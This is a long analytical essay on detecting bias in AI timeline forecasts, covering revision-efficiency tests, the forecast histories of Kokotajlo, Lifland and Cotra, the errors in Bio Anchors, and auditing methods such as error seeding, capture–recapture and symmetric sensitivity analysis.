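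A forecast that kept moving the same way looks more biased in hindsight than it was. If a vaccine is unusually effective, early estimates of its effectiveness will usually be too low, and each new trial will tend to raise them, however good the statisticians are. Before the trials, nobody could have known that the estimates would rise rather than fall.

### The Nordhaus and Augenblick–Rabin tests

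In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed testing whether each revision of a forecast predicts the next one. The test uses successive forecasts of the same quantity, such as economic growth in a given year. The auditor fits r(t) = a + b × r(t−1) + error, where r(t) is the latest revision and r(t−1) is the one before it. For an efficient forecaster, b is zero, because the forecast already reflects any information in the previous revision.

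Suppose instead that each quarter a forecaster moves only halfway towards what the evidence supports. News that justifies a rise of 10 percentage points then produces a rise of 5, followed by 2.5 and 1.25. Each revision is half the previous one, so b is 0.5. Nordhaus found this kind of persistence in published forecasts and concluded that forecasters hold on to their old views for too long.

Revisions can also keep moving the same way for innocent reasons. The economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson have argued that forecasters who update correctly can still make revisions that look predictable afterwards if they are gradually learning about a slow-moving trend. Someone forecasting AI without knowing the underlying rate of progress is in much the same position.

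*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) introduces a test that also detects forecasts that jump around too much. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

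The equality follows from the martingale property, E[q] = p, where p is the old probability and q is the new one. This property makes the expected value of (q − p)² equal to E[q²] − p². The expected fall in uncertainty, from p − p² to q − q², is also E[q²] − p².

A forecaster at 50% who learns the answer all at once moves to 0% or 100%. The movement is 0.5² = 0.25, and uncertainty also falls by 0.25. A forecaster who switches between 50% and 60%, making ten moves and ending at 50%, accumulates movement of 10 × 0.1² = 0.10 without becoming any more certain. If this happens on question after question, the forecaster is overreacting. A forecaster who climbs from 50% to 100% in five equal steps has movement of only 0.05, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. If this happens repeatedly, it would suggest that the forecaster updates too slowly.

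A single series of forecasts can't show whether a forecaster updates correctly, because movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only on average. In the earthquake example, uncertainty starts at 0.16. If ten years pass without an earthquake, it falls to zero with total movement of just 0.004, a fortieth of the reduction. In the one case out of five where the earthquake happens, the jump to 100% adds at least 0.64, which brings the average movement across all cases up to 0.16. An auditor who looked only at the quiet decades would wrongly conclude that good forecasters update too slowly. All forecasts of human-level AI so far resemble those quiet decades, because human-level AI hasn't arrived.

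Noise distorts both tests. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows this for the movement test in a study of language models. If each stated probability includes a random error with variance σ², every recorded change includes two such errors, which add 2σ² to the expected movement. With errors of about 3 percentage points, 50 revisions add 0.09, more than half of the earthquake forecaster's total. A figure that is too high by accident also pushes one revision up and the next down, which can keep Nordhaus's test from detecting real sluggishness. Carlsmith's risk estimate was noisy in this way because it shifted with his mood.

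### Measurements from forecasting platforms

When Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to real forecasts, they found that individuals moved their forecasts more than their gains in certainty justified, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's complaint. Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2020 that Good Judgment Project forecasters who made frequent small revisions were more accurate than those who made rare large ones, which is evidence against treating small revisions as a fault.

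*Martingale Score* (2025) used questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket to test language models instead of people. It measures whether a belief's current level predicts its next change. The models often became entrenched, with high probabilities tending to rise further and low ones to fall further. Skew can't explain this, because it affects how often a forecast rises, not the average change.

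These studies cover many resolved questions, which the tests need. AI forecasts provide less evidence. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But they were all predicting the same 18 months, and a single unexpectedly fast period would make most of them err in the same direction. Their errors therefore amount to far fewer independent observations than there were forecasters.

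AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a different result from an earlier contest, a survey about AI progress in 2025. Participants were about right on benchmark scores overall, and those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. If those who expected it later had been systematically ignoring evidence of fast progress, they should have done worse.

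### Two forecasters since 2018

The AI Futures Project has published the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table combines that history with the April 2026 update, which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
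|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
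| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Some of the movements are less reliable than they look. Kokotajlo's first two medians were reconstructed from the probabilities he gave for human-level AI by 2040, which were 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020, so a change of 10 percentage points appears as a change of 20 years. His November 2020 figure was for the point of no return, after which people could no longer change the outcome, rather than for AGI. The project's graph also plots a forecast that gives only a year at the middle of that year. Lifland's "2035" from November 2025 therefore appears half a year later than the "January 2035" that followed, which looks like a revision but probably wasn't one.

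Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. The skew from a constant hazard can't explain this, because years without AGI push the median later. The skew from being torn between an early and a late scenario might, because a forecaster in that position can expect the median to move earlier. When each scenario has a probability near 50%, a small change in belief can shift the median by decades.

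The probability of arrival by 2036 better shows how surprising the run was. In 2021 Lifland roughly agreed with another forecaster's estimate of just over 10% for transformative AI by that year. By July 2022 Lifland's estimate was about 20%, and by April 2025, with a median of 2031, it must have been above 50%. If a forecaster is rational, a probability of 10% has at most a one in five chance of ever rising to 50%. The increase was therefore surprising given the 2021 forecast, but not extraordinary, and part of it may come from the change in definition from transformative AI to AGI.

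The reasons Lifland gave for the revisions are more informative than the dates. In 2022, AI had done much better than expected on MATH, a mathematics test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In December 2024, scores on RE-Bench were higher than Lifland would have guessed, and early versions of the AI 2027 timeline model gave earlier dates than expected. But Lifland attributed the mid-2024 revision at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. In 2021, Lifland had discounted such people's views because those drawn to AI safety are selected for expecting AI soon. Under Carlsmith's argument, if Lifland had foreseen being persuaded by them, Lifland should have revised the forecast immediately. The history can't show whether Lifland foresaw this. It was written partly from memory, and Lifland no longer remembered exactly what had prompted the January 2024 revision.

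Kokotajlo's record looks more like Yudkowsky's ideal. After a large jump in 2020, his median stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 for five years, moving earlier and then later. Lifland's median moved from 2060 to 2031 over four years. Kokotajlo may have seen in 2020 what Lifland understood only gradually, but Lewis's overconfident forecaster would also have seen other people's views converge on his own. Nobody can score either series until AGI arrives or the early dates pass.

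The same evidence sometimes moved the two forecasters in opposite directions. In early 2025, the gaps argument behind the second AI 2027 model helped persuade Kokotajlo to move from 2027 to 2028, while the two models' results led Lifland to move from 2032 to 2031. Lifland had described this effect when discussing METR's time-horizon measurements. He said that someone who gave AGI a 50% chance by 2027 should go down a little, someone at 20 to 25% should stay about the same, and someone at 10% or less should probably go up. An auditor who saw only one forecaster's series would see the direction of the revision but not that the evidence had moved both forecasters towards a middle position.

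A crude version of Nordhaus's test counts how often each revision went the same way as the one before. Up to April 2026, excluding periods with no change, the directions matched in 11 of the 15 consecutive pairs of revisions in the two series. If a fair coin decided each direction, at least 11 pairs would match 6% of the time. But the two men work together, build the same models and read the same evidence, so the 15 pairs are not independent. A coin is also the wrong comparison because medians can drift. Lifland's revisions to later dates in July and November 2025 also came from successive stages of correcting and rebuilding the same model, which could mean either that new findings kept arriving or that he absorbed one finding slowly.

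A forecaster's advance statement about what would change the forecast can be more informative than several further medians. Shortly after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo said he would wait for that summer's results and then revise his forecast. He expected it to be clear by the summer if the time-horizon trend was accelerating, in which case he would move his dates earlier. In August 2025 he instead moved his median later, to the end of 2029. He had named evidence that would make his dates earlier, and he did not simply move them earlier whatever the results, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to defend early dates.

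### The updates of August and November 2026

The next changes were again towards earlier dates. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AGI, in the sense used in the table, would arrive before 2028, so an individual author's median could fall on either side of the start of that year. They also expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

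It is disputed whether they should have seen this coming. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the changes were in the right direction but that many people made them months late. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of development, and Mowshowitz asked what anyone had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to contain. This is Carlsmith's complaint applied to timelines. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

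If the August model was reasonable to give such an acceleration less than a 4% chance, METR's report was a surprise that should occur about once in 25 such checks, and a large revision was the correct response. If Mowshowitz is right, the 4% was much too low, given what the companies had already disclosed. In its April update, the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to the views of some company researchers it respected, who expected automated AI research sooner than it did. The series of medians can't show how much weight those views deserved, which is a matter of judgement.

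Tadepalli argued the opposite, that people were updating too quickly and in a "suspiciously asymmetric" way. The same essay describes evidence that should have pushed dates later. Anthropic staff had reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its newest AI instead of an older model, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. By Tadepalli's calculation, those answers imply that AI makes research work only about 1.3 times faster. Google DeepMind had also caught up with its rivals in public models, although its research automation looked less advanced than Anthropic's. Skew would not explain why a forecaster moved their dates by years in response to METR's report but not at all in response to evidence like this.

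The authors could make the next revision easier to judge by using Yudkowsky's idea of forecasting their own forecasts. Suppose one of them now gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and thinks there is a 75% chance that new measurements will raise this to 60% by March. For the average forecast to remain 50%, it must fall to 20% in the other 25% of cases. If the author can't imagine any result by March that would lower it that far, 50% is already too low.

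## Telling selective scrutiny from a model that really was wrong in one direction

When revisions clearly lean one way and chance is an unlikely cause, an auditor still has to choose among five main explanations, each of which predicts something the others don't.

| Explanation | What an auditor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong in that direction | Later measurements miss the model's inputs on the same side, including inputs that nobody had criticized |
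| One cause moved several parameters | Withdrawing a single finding or argument would reverse most of the patches |
| New evidence arrived | Patches follow data releases, and opposite results produce opposite patches |
| The model attracted reviewers of one view | The direction of a patch depends on who proposed it |
| Reviewers searched selectively | The same reviewer finds errors of one kind more often than equally obvious errors of the other kind |

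A model with a famously early date, such as AI 2027's, can attract mostly reviewers who think the date is too early, even if none of them changes standards partway through. Recruiting a wider range of reviewers solves this problem. It helps less if each reviewer searches selectively, because the new reviewers will also search selectively, in whichever direction they prefer.

Several explanations can be true at once, and this was probably the case for the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s.

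### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra published the Bio Anchors timeline model in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy. The model estimates how much computation would be needed to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when a developer could afford it. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Nobody knew how many transformative AI would take, so Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology. One started from the computation a human brain performs. Another, at 10^45 operations, counted all the computation animal brains performed during evolution.

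Forecasters had been using the brain in this way for decades, and their revisions had not always made the date earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Cotra added an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cotra's model multiplied computing power by the gain from better algorithms to get effective compute, and its median date for having enough effective compute was about 2050.

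Critics often attacked the biological guesses, which looked strange, but Astral Codex Ten found in February 2026 that they had hardly mattered. The highest and lowest guesses cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. A reviewer who removed only the 10^45 figure, because it pushed the forecast date later, would have upset that balance.

The growth rate of effective compute mattered far more than the compute requirement. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later data showed 10.7-fold growth. If transformative AI needs 10^12 times the effective compute of GPT-3, reaching that level takes about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate.

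On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the error came from one parameter. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the later figure was 3 times. The rest came from smaller errors in the same direction, such as leaving out the growing length of training runs. Cotra's forecasts for spending and chip prices were close.

This is good evidence that the model's inputs really were wrong in one direction. The data covered all the growth inputs, including the ones Cotra got nearly right, so the result didn't depend on where a critic chose to look. Other estimates of algorithmic progress are also far above 1.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a much higher figure for a related quantity,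 the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing AI.

The errors may also share a cause. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, researchers at the University of Chicago report that the largest algorithmic advances have needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. If so, faster growth in computing power also speeds up algorithms, and a forecaster who underestimates one will tend to underestimate the other.

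### The recalculation of Davidson's model

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes Davidson's 2023 successor to Bio Anchors, which includes the research that AI does before it can do everything. Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do 20% of them. The interactive version of the model originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040.

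John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) put newer figures into this model. Crox calculates that effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in the original, while Epoch AI's data implied about 12-fold. These figures differ somewhat from Alexander's but lead to the same conclusion. The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox called his second change "more debatable". He estimated that AI in 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The model assumes a fixed gap in effective compute between doing 1% of tasks and doing all of them, so this estimate determines how much more compute full automation needs. The change lowered the total computation required for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. This change alone gives a date of 2032, and both changes together give late 2028. Crox also built slower and faster scenarios, and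 the mean across them was 2030.

Epoch AI's numbers account for less than half of the shift, although Alexander's essay attributes the 2030 date to them. The date moved roughly eleven years, from 2040 to late 2028. Epoch AI's numbers move it about five years earlier if applied first and about three if applied second. The rest of the shift depends on the 2.5%, a judgement that Crox thought could reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 10%. A modeller who wanted an early date could have chosen a high value.

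Crox did consider errors in both directions. His main scenario slows the growth of computing power and algorithms from 2025, because companies might not be able to pay for the old pace. He also pointed out that the model allows no time for training and deploying each new AI, which probably makes its takeoff too fast, but he did not correct this.

### Did the date come before the model?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested a less innocent explanation in reply to Alexander. Social pressure may have more or less settled in advance the date that Bio Anchors arrived at. If Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, other parameters would have changed to keep the date sounding reasonable. Ngo suspected the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not deliberate deception, and thought the same pressure might explain Carlsmith's original 5% estimate of catastrophe. As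 evidence, he pointed out that Cotra and Carlsmith both later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving.

Alexander replied that looking into it had made him believe this less. Cotra had used the only existing study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose another value, and nearly everything else in the model was about right. She had rounded the study's figure down when she could have rounded it up, but he thought the date would have been far too late either way.

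The study, by Hernandez and Brown, measured the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The amount halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year. Cotra lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years, partly because researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but not on a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet. In the example with steady growth, that adjustment accounts for about three and a half of the ten years between the two dates, so most of the error would have remained without it, as Alexander argued.

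Cotra had slightly more freedom than Alexander's reply implies. She knew of one older study of six fields, although a colleague thought its results were consistent with a similar or somewhat slower rate. Hernandez and Brown had also found faster gains for some Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as a commenter pointed out under Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

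Ngo used the same update to answer Alexander. Cotra had raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. None of her reasons was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Ngo argued that a reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date, so the model had enough adjustable parts to keep the date late. He also quoted Cotra as saying that the changes came mostly from thinking and talking with people, and less from events in the world.

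The list of reasons in Cotra's update largely bears this out. Four of the seven reasons for an earlier date were changes to the argument or the structure of the model:

- Automating AI research might be enough to transform the world, without first automating the rest of science.
- AI might not need expensive training on long tasks.
- Enlarging a language model to roughly the size of a brain might be enough.
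- Growing investment, and AI itself, would speed up research.

Two more were observations that larger models had kept improving and that scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected. The last corrected Cotra's estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low. She also gave reasons for a later date, including new evidence that large models need more training data than she had assumed, but found these reasons much weaker.

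Other evidence counts against Ngo's suspicion. Cotra and Carlsmith both revised their estimates before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed many people's opinions about AI. Bio Anchors predicted in 2020 that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, while superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million. An author under pressure to sound reasonable would probably have chosen a figure closer to theirs.

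Ngo acknowledged that the social-pressure explanation is hard to refute. Dated drafts of the model would be the best evidence, because they would show whether corrections that made the predicted date earlier tended to be followed by adjustments elsewhere that restored the original one.

### Critics who push only one way

By 2022 Cotra was worried because she constantly heard that her forecast dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. She thought almost everyone outside her circle would have said they were too early, but she was less curious about their objections than she felt she should be. She also spent much more time imagining fast progress than slow progress. But she had an incentive to change her dates too little, since a large revision would make her earlier views look less reasonable.

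Cotra's critics were an unrepresentative group, but the later data on growth supported them. If nearly all the reviewers share one view, an auditor has reason to look for evidence from outside the group, but not yet to reject their corrections.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky charged that Open Philanthropy and others had arrived at bad timelines by invalid reasoning, let those timelines control funding, and promoted them over saner views. He invited people to refute this. One commenter accused him of being one-sided himself, saying that he had strongly criticized forecasts around 2050 but had barely objected to prominent forecasts of human-level AI by 2027.

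The commenter found one exception, a tweet from December 2022 in which Yudkowsky guessed that AI would take surprisingly long to get from ChatGPT to human level. Even there, he gave a child conceived that month only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which suggests a median of about 2028 for human extinction. In 2017 he had also bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. The commenter argued that if the earliest forecasts turn out to be wrong, Cotra deserves some credit for pushing against them.

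Yudkowsky answered that he had mainly told Cotra that neither of them knew the date and that her premises were false. He thought it fair to ask someone who calls an estimate invalid which way it errs, so he had also told her that her dates were too late. He had disliked the title of AI 2027 because he thought it would hurt the team's credibility when 2027 came, but he hadn't expected an objection to have any effect. He had also long told people to stop trading timelines. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might have made a mistake.

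This answer is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's motives, but the public record is still one-sided because he published his objections to late dates and mostly kept his objections to early ones to himself. Anyone who counts only published criticism will miss the objections that critics had but didn't think were worth publishing.

Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views, and Yudkowsky also accused it of giving all the prize money to arguments for later dates and lower risk. An auditor could compare the winners with the full list of entries. If most entries argued for later dates or lower risk, the results may reflect who entered. If the entries were balanced and the winners weren't, the judges may have been selective, or the essays on one side may have been better.

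### Recent forecasts against results

Comparing forecasts with known answers can reveal errors in one direction without relying on a reviewer. Participants in the survey about AI progress in 2025 were about right on benchmarks overall, and Epoch AI has published fuller results. Half of the 421 participants expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
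|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly low |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | High |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | Low |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | Low |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | Slightly low |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Low |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | High |

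Five forecasts were too low and two were too high. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. OpenAI also raised its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

The largest miss was on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. It gave $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the companies' combined revenue rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew almost fivefold, so even a forecaster who started from the right figure and expected it to triple would still have guessed too low, at about $19 billion.

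The more recent forecasts that Todd scored lean much more towards underestimating AI. Todd himself predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

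Not everyone erred in that direction. Overall progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in AI 2027, although the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Todd blames two mistakes for many of his wrong forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow, not fully appreciating that going from 2% to 4% is a similar advance to going from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate. A few shared causes can therefore produce a long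 run of errors in the same direction, even without selective scrutiny.

A published score is of little use to an auditor if it omits the direction of the misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Those totals would be the same whether the predictions had overestimated or underestimated progress.

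### Planting errors in both directions

An auditor can test for selective searching with error seeding, a technique from software testing in which someone plants known errors in a copy of a program and counts how many the reviewers find. The auditor plants equal numbers of errors in each direction, such as ten that make a model's date too early and ten that make it too late. Their effects should cancel, so that reviewers can't detect the errors from a shift in the date.

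Suppose the reviewers find eight of the ten errors that make the date too early, but only three of the ten that make it too late. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a result at least this uneven would occur if direction made no difference. Of the 167,960 ways to choose 11 errors from 20, 5,860 (3.5%) include at least eight that make the date too early. Adding the equally uneven results in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.07.

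Ten errors on each side are too few for a reliable test. Even if the reviewers' true detection rates were 80% and 30%, the p-value would fall below 0.05 only about 43% of the time. With 20 errors on each side, the p-value would be 0.004 if reviewers found 16 on one side and 6 on the other.

The detection rates can also show how lopsided the model's real errors were. Suppose the same reviewers find 12 real errors that make the date too early and 3 that make it too late. If they find 80% of the first kind and 30% of the second, the model originally had about 15 errors that made the date too early and 10 that made it too late. About 3 of the first kind and 7 of the second are still in the model. The model did lean towards early dates, but much less than the patches suggest, and the reviewers were selective too.

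The planted errors have to be equally hard to find in both directions. One way to ensure this is to make two copies of the model with mirror-image errors and give each copy to half the reviewers. If a growth rate is 20% too high in one copy, it is 20% too low in the other. Reviewers should know beforehand that the model contains planted errors, and the auditor has to remove all of those errors afterwards.

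Error seeding works for bugs, mistyped data and faulty equations, where the auditor knows the right answer, but not for a threshold nobody can measure, because there is no correct value to replace with a wrong one.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Capture–recapture requires no planted errors. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* explains that biologists first proposed it to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If half is, the first catch probably included about half the population. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

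Suppose one reviewer finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same. The second reviewer has found *m/a* of the errors the first one found. If the second reviewer detects errors at that same rate across the whole model, the total number of errors is *a × b/m*. An auditor looking for bias calculates this total separately for each direction of error.

| | Errors that make the date too early | Errors that make the date too late |
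|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found | 9 | 3 |
| Second reviewer found | 8 | 4 |
| Both found | 6 | 1 |
| Different errors found in all | 11 | 6 |
| Estimated total | 12 | 12 |
| Estimated number missed | 1 | 6 |

In this example, the reviewers found nearly twice as many errors that make the date too early as errors that make it too late, although the model probably had equal numbers of each. Fixing only the errors they found would leave the date too late.

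With numbers this small, one more shared finding can change the estimate a lot. If both reviewers had found the same two errors that make the date too late, instead of just one, the estimated total would fall from 12 to 6 and the estimated number missed from 6 to 1.

The method also has a mixed record in software. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that its assumptions don't fully hold there, so it underestimates the remaining faults. One reason can be that both reviewers find the easy faults, which makes their detection rates look higher than they are. A correction based on past experience improved the estimates in Wohlin and colleagues' experiment, but Padberg (2002) cites two other studies that found the existing methods far too unreliable.

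Reviewers who share a bias are an even bigger problem. If two reviewers look only for the most obvious errors that make a date too late, they may find the same three. The formula then gives a total of three, so they seem to have found every error. Reviewers should work separately and, if possible, disagree about what the answer should be. Error seeding can detect a shared bias because the auditor knows about the planted errors even when every reviewer misses them.

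Neither method has a well-known application to an AI risk model, though lesser-known ones may exist. The public critiques of AI 2027 are a poor substitute for a capture–recapture test. titotal raised at least one objection that would make the predicted date earlier, but the main objections from Peter Johnson, the other paid critic, would all make it later. Because the two found no common error whose correction would make the date earlier, the formula divides by zero and can't estimate how many such errors they missed.

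## Running sensitivity analysis evenly in both directions

Sensitivity analysis measures how far a forecast moves when a reviewer raises or lowers a parameter. A reviewer can do this even for a threshold whose correct value is unknown, where no one can plant an error. To counter selective scrutiny, the analysis has to be symmetric, meaning that the reviewer moves every parameter in both directions and uses one rule to decide how far.

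### The procedure

The reviewer first chooses a rule for setting every parameter's low and high values, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of what experts consider likely. The reviewer records the rule and the values before the first run, because someone who has seen the results could widen a range to get the answer they want. The reviewer then runs the model twice for each parameter, at its low value and at its high value, while holding the other parameters at their central values. The results go in a tornado diagram, a bar chart with the longest bars at the top. Bars run left for earlier dates and right for later ones, so any lopsidedness is visible. Finally, the reviewer varies all the parameters together.

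Suppose AI could replace a company's coders after 12 more doublings of its time horizon. If the next doubling takes five months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the wait is 35.9 months.

| Parameter | Low, central and high values | Largest shift earlier (months) | Largest shift later (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the first doubling, in months | 4, 5, 6 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
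| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| Doublings needed | 10, 12, 14 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| All three together | | 14.5 | 25.6 |

Moving the parameters together shows a much larger risk on the late side, although the three separate tests add up to a fairly even total of about 18 months earlier and 20 months later. Each of two extra doublings adds less than a month and a half in the central case, but about three months if the first doubling is slow and the later ones barely speed up.

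All three extremes will rarely occur at once. If the parameters are independent and the high values are 90th percentiles, the chance that all three are at least that high is one in 1,000. A Monte Carlo simulation is a better final step than a single worst case because it draws extreme combinations only as often as the ranges imply.

### Equal steps with unequal effects

A bar can be lopsided even when the range tested is symmetric. If the first doubling takes t months and each one takes d times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take t + td + td² + …, which equals t/(1 − d) if d is below 1. With t = 5 months, values of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 for d give 42, 50 and 62.5 months. Lowering d from 0.90 by 0.02 therefore shortens the total by about 8 months, while raising it by the same amount lengthens the total by 12.5. Lowering d by 0.08 gives 28 months, and raising it by 0.08 gives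 250. A parameter of this kind produced the 21-year shift that METR found in the AI Futures Project's model.

If d is equally likely to be 0.88 or 0.92, the average is 52 months. Widening the range of d evenly around 0.90 therefore makes the average date later, although nobody has argued for a later date.

The choice of scale can hide an imbalance like this. A modeller could describe the same parameter by how much shorter each doubling is than the last, which is 10% in the central case. Multiplying and dividing that figure by 1.25 gives 12.5% and 8%, and the wait becomes 40 or 62.5 months, an equal proportional change in each direction. A rule such as "plus or minus 20%" therefore gives a different test depending on how the modeller wrote the equation. Percentiles avoid this problem, because the 10th percentile of d describes the same case as the 90th percentile of the shortening.

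### The return to research

A parameter in takeoff models behaves similarly. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort is proportional to software quality. Doubling quality requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. The AI doing that research is twice as good, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

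At r = 1 the two effects cancel, and the pace of progress stays steady. Above 1 progress accelerates without any extra computing power or people, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Below 1 it slows down. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take 6.3 times as long as the first doubling if r is 1.2, 10 times as long if r is 1.0, and 24.6 times as long if r is 0.8. Lowering r from 1.0 by 0.2 therefore adds about four times as much time as raising it by 0.2 saves.

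Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gets an r of 1.07 from efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year and staff growth of about 2.4-fold. The same paper lists estimates from the research group Forethought (by Eth and Davidson, and by Davidson and Houlden), as well as estimates by Ho and Whitfill and by Erdil and colleagues. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a value of about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year.

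| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range | Time for ten doublings, at the central r (first doubling = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | about 1 | | 10 |
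| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 20.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | | 1–4 | |

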